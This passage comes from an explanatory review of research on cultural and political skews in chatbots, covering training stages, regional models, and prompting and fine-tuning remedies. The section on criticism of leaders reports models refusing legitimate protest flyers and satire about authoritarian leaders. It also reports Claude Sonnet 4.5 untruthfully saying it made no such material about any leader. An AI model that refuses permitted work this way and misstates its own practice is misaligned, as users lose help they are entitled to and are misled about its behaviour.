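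Preference training then changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values. This fits the formula. If both answers recommend sharing your feelings and one is just clearer, the raters' choice gives no information about obedience, so the two views get equal scores and their odds stay the same however small β is. Preference training did change the models' stances when the researchers built pairs of answers with contrasting values.

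Even ordinary data sometimes had a larger effect. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.27 with one training method, by 0.20 with another and by 0.01 with a third. Preference training can therefore produce the near-uniform answers that the theory predicts, but on many questions of value its data may contain little that favors such answers.

### Raters and written principles

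The raters may be a source of the Western skew, but what is known about them does not fit the simple explanation that most were Westerners. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the roughly 40 contractors hired as raters. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about half were Southeast Asian, nearly 90 per cent had a degree, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

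The raters' education fits the lean towards educated Americans that Santurkar and colleagues found, but their nationalities do not suggest a Western skew. However, OpenAI had selected them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers, and gave them detailed instructions. A rater in Manila following those instructions may reward much the same answers as a rater in California. We can also infer little about the raters companies employ now from nineteen people in 2022.

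A reward model is built on a language model, so its scores depend on that model as well as on the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found different value biases in reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and traced them to the base models. The differences remained when the researchers trained new reward models on the same preference data. A bias from pretraining can therefore enter a chatbot through both the model that writes the answers and the one that scores them.

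When developers replace human raters with a model that follows written principles, they make the standard explicit but can lose the raters' disagreement. If 60 raters in 100 would prefer A but the judging model, applying its principles, picks A 95 times in 100, the gap in scores rises from 0.405 to ln 19, or 2.94. Even with β = 1, a chatbot that started evenly divided would then give A 95 per cent of the time.

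The same pressure can produce balance if a principle favours answers that describe both sides, as Anthropic's trait about hiding Claude's politics does. Training can then make such answers nearly universal. Omissions matter too. The company guidelines Hagendorff examined do not ask for respect for authority, so they give a judge that follows them no reason to reward advice based on deference. The studies comparing models before and after post-training did not test principles separately, so they cannot show how large this effect is.

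### Politics before and after

For some years, the usual view was that post-training produced most of the left lean. David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) was an influential source for this view. According to *POW* (2025), a later study of how extreme models' views can get, 23 of the 24 models Rozado tested came out left of centre, and fine-tuning on politically slanted text could move a model in either direction. The base models he tested scored close to the centre, but those scores are hard to interpret because the models often failed to answer coherently, and a model that answered at random would score there too.

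*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that other early studies, mostly about American politics, also found a stronger left lean in post-trained models than in base models. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that later work confirmed the lean but found that the early tests had exaggerated it. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished model, which weakens the idea that base models are neutral.

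A fair comparison needs a test that base models can take. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave models 60 of a Swiss member of parliament's answers to an election questionnaire, then had them predict that member's answer to another question. The examples show a base model what kind of answer should come next. The researchers repeated this for 192 members and measured bias as the average predicted chance of a "yes" minus the share of members who had said yes.

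About 30 per cent of the members agreed with the statement that a child does best when one parent stays at home full-time. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated support for this traditional view, predicting about 51 per cent agreement. After post-training, the model predicted only about 3 per cent, even though it could draw on the members' other 60 answers. The smaller 8B model changed in the same way.

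This was the clearest reversal among seven statements. Averaged over all seven, the size of the 70B model's bias barely changed, from 9.2 to 9.4 percentage points, while the 8B model's more than doubled, from 12.8 to 28.7. Haller and colleagues conclude that post-training usually has a fairly small effect, which fits the larger model better than the smaller one.

The pattern looks different when models write freely. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B continue 84 openings, many of them political. The base model took sides, but not consistently the same side. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, would "be a disaster for the American people". The post-trained model described the policies or listed arguments on each side.

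Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may result from forcing models to choose. That may explain part of the lean, but Röttger and colleagues found a consistent one in ordinary writing tasks, where eight models were free to be neutral. Some of Tam's openings also invite a partisan reply, such as one about what the conservative Heritage Foundation promotes. Tam's comparison is still useful because it shows that post-training can make a model less partisan. A base model that argues for both sides at different times may be balanced on average even though few of its individual answers are.

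### Why chatbots choose Japan

The clearest evidence that post-training adds a cultural preference concerns Japan. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture that name no country, such as "What values shape family life in region/place?", and translated them into 24 languages. They put all the questions to eight chatbots, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, with the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." Another model identified the countries in each answer, with 98 per cent accuracy in a check of 264 answers.

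The chatbots mostly chose a country where the question's language is official. Among other countries, five chatbots named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the two equally often. The eight chatbots' 10,560 English answers referred to Japan 2,893 times. Japan was less prominent in politics and history than in other subjects.

The researchers then compared base and post-trained versions of eight open models, in English only. They scored how evenly each model spread its references across countries, from 0 (always the same country) to 1 (all countries equally often). After post-training, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for Mistral 7B and from 0.79 to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B. Only Gemma 2 9B's score rose, from 0.70 to 0.71. Most of the models mentioned more countries after post-training but gave a larger share of their references to the United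 States and Japan.

All four OLMo models changed most during supervised fine-tuning. This can be measured because their developers also release the version between supervised fine-tuning and the later stages. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 as a base model, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 at the end. In the other three models, later training also reversed only part of the change, if any.

The base models' answers may be more even partly because they are more random, since these models are worse at following a request to choose a place. They also received a reworded prompt. But randomness would not explain why models from several companies all came to favour the same two countries. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not identify which fine-tuning examples favour Japan. Perhaps people who write example answers about "culture" tend to pick a country that readers will find both familiar and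 distinctive.

The preference for Japan shows that an American chatbot can favour a non-Western country, though favouring Japan is not the same as favouring Japanese values. The structural view is incomplete, because the amount of text about each country does not explain why this preference grew after pretraining.

Ryan, Held and Yang found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) that post-training improved models' abilities in several languages but increased disparities between English dialects and between countries' opinions. In a newer and larger test, *Location Not Found* (2026), Google researchers Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in 12 languages without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, an average of 50 per cent of responses gave the American answer, which would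 have been right for the countries concerned only 26 per cent of the time.

The researchers compared base and post-trained versions by giving both the same three neutral examples to follow. The American lean was stronger after post-training in every model family. The lean towards some countries over others that share their language, such as Spain over Honduras, generally weakened. This is probably because post-trained models list more possible answers, and the United States is often among the extras. When asked in Korean for an international phone code, for example, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan.

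That fault is mild because the Korean user still gets the right code. Across all 32 models, only 6.5 per cent of responses replaced the local answer with the American one. Mor-Lan and colleagues also tested facts rather than values, so a model could use America as its standard example without giving American advice about families.

### Stereotypes that hardly change

The largest comparison of training stages seems to contradict these results. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models, most of them from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families. It compared the probabilities the models gave to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The models began to favour stereotypes very early. In OLMo 2 1B, this preference rose most steeply in the first 7 per cent of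 pretraining, as the model was acquiring basic language skills, and post-training changed its overall level little.

The early rise fits Resnik's view that models learn stereotypes as they learn the rest of language. Stereotypes were also stronger where the training text linked the words more closely. Changing the mixture of text made little difference. Models trained on different mixtures of two large web collections scored between 61 and 63.5 per cent on one test, where 50 per cent would mean no preference for stereotypes.

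But this study measured the probability of sentences that the researchers had written, while the studies of Japan and of American facts measured what models chose to write. A chatbot may assign a higher probability to "lazy" than to "diligent" after "Italy is known for being full of" and yet never begin such a sentence on its own. Post-training could therefore transform a model's default answers without changing these underlying associations, as GPT-4o-mini's refusals also suggested. The study tested only models with at most 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and it covered stereotypes about groups such as women and ethnic minorities, not national values or party politics. Yahia and colleagues infer that developers must intervene during pretraining to remove bias, but their evidence supports this more strongly for the associations they measured than for the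 advice chatbots give.

### How much is present before post-training

The direction of a chatbot's political lean seems to come largely from pretraining, at least in models whose training text researchers can inspect. Post-training has more influence on how often a chatbot takes a side, and it can work in either direction. Fine-tuning on WildChat made models more neutral, while in the examples used to fine-tune OLMo 3, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about six to one. The available comparisons use different tests and mostly small models, so they can't give a single figure for how much of the lean comes from each stage.

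Post-training strengthens the cultural skew in which countries and facts models mention, but there is much less evidence about its effect on values. Base models already mention the United States more than most countries. Supervised fine-tuning adds much of the concentration on the United States and Japan, and post-training makes American facts a more common point of reference. Answers to the question about stay-at-home parents suggest that post-training can move a model away from a traditional view of the family, but this is one question in one country. None of these comparisons tested the same model on the ten questions behind the cultural map before and after post-training, so we still don't know how much of the Western skew in values comes from each stage.

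Where supervised fine-tuning causes the skew, a developer can change it far more cheaply than by repeating pretraining. The fine-tuning examples are few enough for people to read and rewrite, and Bhatia and colleagues' experiments show that training the same base model on a different set can produce different stances.

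## Does the Western skew disappear in other languages or in models built elsewhere?

If a chatbot's lean comes from the people who build it, a chatbot made in Bengaluru or Abu Dhabi should lean differently from one made in San Francisco. If it comes from the main language of the training text, a single chatbot should give different advice in Hindi and in English. Outsiders can check both predictions without seeing the training text, and several teams have.

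A difference between Chinese and American models does not show what caused it, because a company's home country affects its staff, laws, customers and training text all at once. Many companies outside the United States also start from an American or French base model and train it further on local text. If their chatbots turn out no different from the base model, the further training may have been too slight. And a chatbot whose Hindi advice differs from its English advice still has a Western skew unless the Hindi advice is closer to what Indians say.

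### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how chatbots describe people. A later version of the paper covers 19 models, 3,991 political figures and the six official languages of the United Nations. *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the findings, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

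The researchers gave a model an open request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", rather than a questionnaire. They then showed the answer to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also labelled each figure with political tags from a set of 61, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, so they could average a model's ratings of everybody who shared a tag.

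Western models were relatively positive about people associated with equality, minority groups, multiculturalism and human rights, while models from Arab countries were relatively negative about the same people. American models writing in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly preferred Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

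Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was much more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok was. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe, while Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well on international leaderboards. If they are right, a company's target market may matter as much as its home country.

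These scores are relative, so they are limited evidence about the Western skew. Before comparing regions, the researchers subtracted the average score for each tag and for each region. If every model described human rights campaigners warmly, but Arab models did so slightly less, the Arab models would appear negative. The results show that models differ by region, but not that a Chinese or Arab model has values typical of China or the Arab world. The study also included only two Arab models. Each model judged its own descriptions, so some differences may come from the judging.

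### Chinese and American models in both languages

Comparing Chinese models writing in Chinese with American models writing in English can't show whether a difference comes from the model's origin or the language. Lim and Röttger (2026) separated the two in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* by prompting each of four models in both languages. They took 30 issues about the United States from Chinese news and 30 about China from American news, and combined them with 100 everyday writing tasks, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X". They phrased each issue three ways, which made 36,000 prompts per model across the two languages. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified the stance of every text. The table gives the share of texts that were mostly or wholly critical of the issue.

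| Model | Issues about China, in English | Issues about China, in Chinese | Issues about the US, in English | Issues about the US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (American) | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (American) | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 (Chinese) | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

In English, DeepSeek was about as critical on Chinese issues as GPT-4o-mini. In Chinese, all four models were less critical on those issues, which fits the evidence that state media in the training text affects answers in Chinese.

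On American issues, by contrast, switching to Chinese made the two Chinese models much more critical but the two American models slightly less so. If the language of the prompt had a fixed effect, all four would have moved in the same direction. The companies must therefore have trained their models on different Chinese text or trained them differently afterwards, but the study doesn't show which.

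The percentages are a rough guide to attitudes towards each country, because a text can criticise an issue without criticising the country it concerns. One of the American issues, for example, is China's publication of a report on human rights in the United States. Across all 60 issues, Lim and Röttger found that language changed the mix of stances slightly more than the model's origin did. Language mattered most for issues about China, and origin mattered most for many issues about the United States.

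### Six models built for India

These studies concern governments and politicians. A model could praise the Chinese government in Chinese and still give Western advice about family, such as telling a user to set boundaries with her mother. To find out whether a locally built model shares local values, researchers have to compare its answers with those of local people.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained for Indian users, including Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, and six general ones, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3.1. When the questions were in English and named no country, Americans' average answers were closer to Indians' on the cultural map than any of the Indian models' answers were.

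A model's exact place on the map depends heavily on wording, but a second test gave a similar result. The researchers chose 94 questions from international opinion surveys on which Indians and Americans disagree. They scored how similar two sets of answers were, with 1 for identical, and calculated each model's tilt as

(similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity of India to the US).

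Tilt runs from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). If a model's answers are 0.5 similar to India's and 0.6 similar to America's, and the two countries are 0.5 similar to each other, its tilt is (0.5 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.5), or −0.2. The division adjusts for how little room a model has to lean towards either country when the two nearly agree.

None of the Indian models had a statistically significant tilt towards India when asked in English. Three tilted towards the United States and the others were close to neutral. Sarvam-M, which had come nearest to India on the map, had a tilt of −0.22. Asking in Hindi helped a little, and two of the smaller models then leaned towards India, by 0.07 and 0.04.

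A model that tilts towards the United States can still represent Americans poorly. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern their country, 53 per cent of people in India said it would be somewhat or very good, while 63 per cent of people in the United States said it would be very bad. Sarvam-M answered "very bad" 98 per cent of the time, which put it closer to the Americans but made its answers much more uniform than theirs. Not every gap of this kind is a fault, since many developers, in India or elsewhere, would be reluctant to release a chatbot that favoured military rule half the time.

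The Indian models were generally no better at answering questions about India either. Agarwal and colleagues used 46 questions about Indian customs to compare four of them with the general models they were built from. One improved, from 50 to 53 per cent correct, and three got worse. Gajendra, for instance, scored 45 per cent, while the original Llama 2 scored 57. The researchers also had 115 Indians write short essays about subjects such as a favourite festival or food, some with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or more exotic.

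At least four of the six Indian models are American or French models with extra training on Indian languages. The study is therefore strong evidence that such training does not remove the skew, but much weaker evidence about how a model would turn out if an Indian company pretrained it on Indian writing from the start. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the skew to a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially for pretraining. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the amount of such text.

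### Does a model have to be cut off from Western text?

*Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) suggests why a model's origin can matter in some studies and not in others. A developer's location would affect the worldview a model reflects only if the training text were largely cut off from Western writing. This could explain why Baidu's chatbot, which was trained on a great deal of Chinese text, reflected Chinese norms in an earlier study by Fenech-Borg and colleagues. A model that has to work well in English would inevitably absorb Western assumptions, wherever its developers live.

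Shahid's own test compared GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B, a small model that the Technology Innovation Institute built in Abu Dhabi and trained partly on Arabic. Both models answered 140 opening questions about the Middle East, each with three follow-ups. Claude then scored the 280 conversations for seven habits that the literary scholar Edward Said had criticised in Western writing about the East. These habits include treating the region as a uniform whole, describing its people as passive, and presenting Western ideas as universal. Scores ran from 0 (absent) to 3 (present throughout).

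The model from Abu Dhabi did worse, with an average of 2.18 against GPT-4's 1.73. The two were almost equal on presenting Western ideas as universal, at 2.58 and 2.49. Shahid found that in 88 per cent of its conversations, GPT-4 began with a disclaimer about the region's enormous diversity and then generalised about "Middle Eastern societies".

The result counts against the hope that building a model in the region is enough to remove the Western skew. It does not test the effect of cutting a model off from Western text, because neither model was cut off from it. As Shahid acknowledges, Falcon is also far smaller than GPT-4, and small models tend to write in cruder generalisations whatever their origin. All the conversations were in English, although Arabic is supposed to be Falcon's strength. Shahid considers the near-equal scores on Western ideas more reliable, because a difference in size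 cannot explain a similarity. But the scores would also be similar if Claude, the judge, gave nearly every answer a high mark on that point, and no independent human raters checked its marks.

The idea also seems too strong for politics. Qwen and DeepSeek write fluent English and must have learned from a lot of it, yet they differed from American models on Tibet, the treatment of Uyghurs and American policy toward Taiwan. Grok and Gemini differed from each other although both come from American companies with access to the same web. A developer can evidently change what a model writes about governments and politicians without a separate body of text, but may still need one to change its assumptions about family or religion, where no company has an obvious reason to intervene.

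### Why Qwen and AceGPT are awkward cases

Chinese and Arabic models also count against the simple theory that a model's values follow its training text. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models shared both the lean towards self-expression that Nguyen and Ahmad found and the lean towards Democrats' positions in ordinary writing tasks. If the theory were right, we would expect them to answer more like people in China, because they were trained on more Chinese text than their American rivals.

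AceGPT's developers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic, partly to suit Arab users' values. Yet the model refused to rate its national pride, which is chatbot behavior that comes from post-training rather than from Arabic writing.

A defender of the theory can reply that Qwen was trained on a great deal of English, that AceGPT began as an American model, and that the researchers' English questions would have drawn on English writing. This may well be right, but Alibaba does not publish how much of Qwen's training text is in each language. Without that figure, the theory can fit any result, because a defender can attribute American-like answers to the English text and Chinese-like answers to the Chinese text. Testing the theory requires predicting a model's values from a known mixture of text before anyone looks at its answers.

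### Fluency without cultural fit

If English training text causes the skew, a chatbot that is better at another language might also reflect that language's speakers better. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, using three sizes of Google's Gemma and three generations of OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese.

The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying a handful of random people on a topic such as abortion and to write down their replies, rather than give its own opinion. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply as for or against, which gave the share of imagined people in favour. The researchers correlated these shares with the real shares in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The prompts named no country, so a prompt in Danish showed only that the user writes Danish.

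Gemma models that scored better on language tests also matched the local population's values better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the match got worse as language skills improved. Even the best correlations were only about 0.4. How consistently a model answered a repeated question predicted the match better than its language skills did. Some apparent progress towards local values may therefore come from answers becoming less random.

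The preference for American values also depended on the language. Five of the six models fitted American opinion better than local opinion in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The Dutch and Danish results count against the idea that more text in a language weakens this preference, because Dutch has several times as many speakers as Danish. Portuguese has far more speakers than either, most of them in Brazil, so a very large amount of text might still weaken it, but three languages besides English are too few to tell.

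Denmark and the Netherlands are Western countries, so Rystrøm and colleagues measured an American skew, not a Western one. A chatbot that gives Danes American answers is still culturally biased. Likewise, the lack of an American lean in Portuguese does not mean that the answers suited Brazil. They may have suited Brazil, Portugal and the United States about equally badly.

### The same ten dilemmas in ten countries

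Jeripity Venkata's audit of advice covers countries much further from the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. For every country except the United States, the dilemmas came in three forms: the local language alone, the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with that sentence. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

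The table gives the average scores for the first and third forms, and a survey score for each country based on five questions about authority, obedience, divorce, religion and women's work.

| Country | Local language, no country named | English, country named | Survey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.78 | 1.94 |
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.08 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 2.55 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 | 2.73 |
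| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | 2.98 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | 3.38 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | 4.07 |

Americans who wrote in English without naming their country got advice that scored 4.23. Changing only the language lowered the score to between 3.90 and 4.10 in seven of the eight other languages, and to 3.15 in Hindi. Naming the country usually had a stronger effect than writing in its language, but the advice still scored well above the survey score in most places.

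Better performance in other languages would not be enough for a country like Nigeria, where English is the official language and the one the study used. A Nigerian who doesn't mention Nigeria sends the same request as an American and gets American advice. The average gap between advice and survey score was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. The paper names India next, at 0.82, but its tables imply gaps of almost 1.2 for both Russia and China.

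The effect of writing in a local language also varies by model. When the user's country was already known, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not differ reliably. The three companies probably all trained on much of the same web text, which suggests that the effect of language depends on choices that differ between companies. But the shifts are small, about 0.14 points, and machine translation of the dilemmas could have contributed to them.

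The pattern reversed for Japan, with the models' advice on average 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey score. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of a hierarchical, group-minded country. The table offers some support for this, since naming Japan produced the same score as naming China, 3.50, although the two countries' survey scores are far apart.

The size of the reversal is doubtful, though. The study gives Japan the maximum score of 5 on both divorce and religion. A national average could be 5 only if every respondent chose the most extreme answer, so these scores probably show Japan's position relative to other countries, not its actual average. Four of the ten dilemmas use those two questions, and any advice that scores below 5 on them counts as too collectivist for Japan. When Jeripity Venkata left out the three dilemmas about marriage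 and women's work, the reversal became slightly stronger, but that calculation still included the two dilemmas that rely on the religion score.

The models were not always individualist. When a dilemma involved a manager who had made a bad decision in a workplace where objecting openly is considered disrespectful, their advice was more deferential than one would expect from the surveys. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned this caution from professional writing such as guides for human resources departments. If so, the caution would also be a product of Western office culture, and a Western skew need not always mean more individualism.

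### Criticism of democratic and authoritarian leaders

Some skews do not favour the West. Chatbots choose Japan when they can write about any country's culture, and several recent models preferred the Global South on questions of taste. According to Euronews (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, reported in July 2026 that chatbots were more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones.

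The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes tests of ten models from six companies. The researchers asked in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The models refused 34 per cent of the requests about the first group and 14 per cent of those about the second.

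Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts for each, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. It sometimes said that it did not make such material about any political leader, which was untrue. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where such flyers are legal. Protesters in Brisbane might therefore find it harder to get help with a flyer against the Saudi government than with one against the British government.

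The models mostly treat places that punish critics differently from places that don't, so the headline about "Western leaders" is misleading. They treated Chile and Japan like Britain, not like Saudi Arabia, so a Western habit of self-criticism can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because English-language writing contains far more mockery of American presidents than of Cambodian kings, and a model that has seen many limericks about Trump may write another more readily. Taiwan is the exception. It protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about it, against 7.5 per cent for the other four free places. The model may treat anything about Taiwan as sensitive because of the dispute with China.

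The models' opinions are also evidence against a preference for authoritarian rule. When they gave a yes-or-no answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer places. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest against a repressive government, but 57 per cent of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for the freer places. Those answers seem to reflect the danger to the user more than approval of the government. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, which gave a favourable answer in all 60 of its replies about China.

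So a model can express liberal democratic views and still give more protection to the leaders who share them least. If even treatment is the standard, this is a bias against elected leaders. It is not inevitable, because Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick requested. Meta's Llama 4 refused none of the requests about the freer group and 30 per cent of those about the other. Oversight Board researchers could not determine the cause, which could be the training text, cautious post-training or a deliberate restriction.

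### Which explanations survive

Models clearly reflect their developers' home countries when they write about governments, but much less when researchers compare their answers about family, religion and authority with those of local people. Neither the developer's nationality nor shared English training text explains this pattern by itself, because nationality would predict differences between models on both kinds of subject and shared text would predict similar answers on both.

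Shared training material and local pressures together explain the pattern better than either does alone. Developers in many countries draw on much the same English-heavy web, and some start from the same few base models, which would give their chatbots similar assumptions about daily life. The chatbots differ on subjects that matter to a particular regulator, owner or group of customers. Chinese officials, for example, examine what a chatbot writes about state power but not its advice on how to talk to one's mother. The two Arab models that Buyl and colleagues tested are a partial exception, since they rated champions of equality and minority groups less favourably than Western models did. However, nobody compared those ratings with Arab public opinion.

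If this explanation is right, the skew is hard to avoid for a company that cannot afford to pretrain its own model, but not for every company. An Indian or Arabic model pretrained mainly on local writing might therefore have local values, provided its developers did not then train it on an American chatbot's answers. None of these studies, however, compared two large models that differed only in whether their developers had started from Western text.

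## How far can the skew be reduced, and what keeps it in place?

A developer who cannot afford to pretrain a new model can still try to change the answers of an existing one. Researchers have tested several ways to change the cultural values expressed in those answers, including adding a sentence to the prompt and retraining the model on survey answers.

### Telling the model whom to answer for

Cultural prompting is the easiest remedy. Tao and colleagues asked the OpenAI models the ten questions behind the cultural map again for each of the 107 countries and territories, replacing "an average human being" with, for example, "an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan". GPT-4o's answers moved closer to local survey answers for 71 per cent of the countries and territories, GPT-4's for 78 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo's for 81 per cent.

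GPT-4o's average distance from the countries fell by about a third, but the results for individual countries varied enormously.

| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | GPT-4o's distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o's answers were already close to those of Finns when nobody mentioned Finland, which left almost no room for improvement. When the researchers asked it to answer as a Finn, its answers became much less accurate, perhaps because it exaggerated what people write about Finns. The result for Taiwan was worse. GPT-4o's answers started at about the average distance from those of Taiwanese people and ended up almost as far away as its answers for Jordan had been before prompting.

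Advice seems harder to change than survey answers. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the advice was still far more individualist than local survey answers in most places, even when the user's country was named. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Kharchenko and colleagues in which models could describe how countries' values differ but often failed to adjust their advice. It also cites a test using about 2,600 short stories about social norms in 75 countries. Even when the researchers supplied the relevant norm, the best model, Mistral 7B, judged about 82 per cent of the stories correctly, compared with 95 per cent for people. Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, so current models may do better.

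Adapting advice to a culture can also make it worse by another standard. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models given a description of a friend with signs of depression rated the depression less severe in Chinese than in English, and were less likely to recommend a therapist. People who speak both languages show a similar pattern, so the Chinese answers may fit local attitudes better, but a friend who needs treatment is less likely to get it. Naming a culture in the prompt also changed the answers, though the effect depended on the model.

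### Retraining on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so users don't have to mention their country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested this in September 2026 on Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and Bielik 11B, a model from the Polish consortium SpeakLeash. The test used one World Values Survey question, which asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 kinds of people, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The latest survey round did not cover Poland, so the researchers used Slovakia instead.

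The score is the average distance a model's answers would have to move along the 1-to-10 scale to match people's answers, divided by 9, the largest possible distance. A perfect match scores 0. Suppose a model always answers 7, while half the people answer 1 and half answer 10. Half of the model's answers would have to move 6 points and half 3 points, an average of 4.5, so the score is 0.5.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
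|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Polish) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (American) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (Chinese) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model matched its home population best, and Qwen matched its own worst. Qwen usually answered 7 or 8 even when answering as a Chinese person, although 52 per cent of Chinese respondents answered 1. Bielik and Gemma both matched China best. The researchers think this is because Chinese answers cluster at one end of the scale, which makes them easier to match.

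However, Gemma's score of 0.199 for China is doubtful, because the paper also reports that Gemma answered 7 for nearly everybody. The average Chinese answer is 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would score at least (7 − 2.8) / 9, or 0.47.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik on the five groups it had matched worst, all American. For each group, they used its most common answer to each of 236 other survey questions, none about religion. Training took 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The distance for the five groups fell by an average of 16.8 per cent, and the fit for Slovaks improved by 10.4 per cent.

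But the fit for Chinese groups worsened by 50.2 per cent, and the five groups with the worst fit were now all older Chinese people. A developer who checked only the average across the 58 groups not in the training data would have missed this, because the average change was not statistically significant.

The researchers take the improvement on religion, which they had left out of the training, as a sign that Bielik learned something general about Americans. But they also report that training raised its answers for almost everyone. That would make the answers more accurate for religious Americans and Slovaks and less accurate for secular Chinese people, even if Bielik had learned nothing about American culture.

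The same method failed with Qwen. After training on five Chinese groups, its answers became less accurate for four of them and hardly changed for the fifth. Qwen is much smaller than Bielik and started further from its targets, so the study can't show why it failed.

Separate versions for separate populations might avoid the trade-off. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, a model that lets users choose a perspective through eleven small add-ons, each trained on the views of a different group. They also cite an experiment by Jinnai, in which examples of Japanese moral norms written in English worked better than examples of Western norms written in Japanese. A developer may therefore gain little by translating the usual training examples, because the translations would express the same values.

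### A debate among five copies of a model

Another remedy requires no training. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of one model answer questions about everyday life as different people: a Dutch urban planner, a student from Guangzhou, a Kenyan health worker, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each copy read the others' answers and revised its own to find common ground. The model then combined the five answers into one. In an example about food, ordinary answers suggested dishes such as hotpot or roast chicken, while the debate also produced mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, an East African maize porridge.

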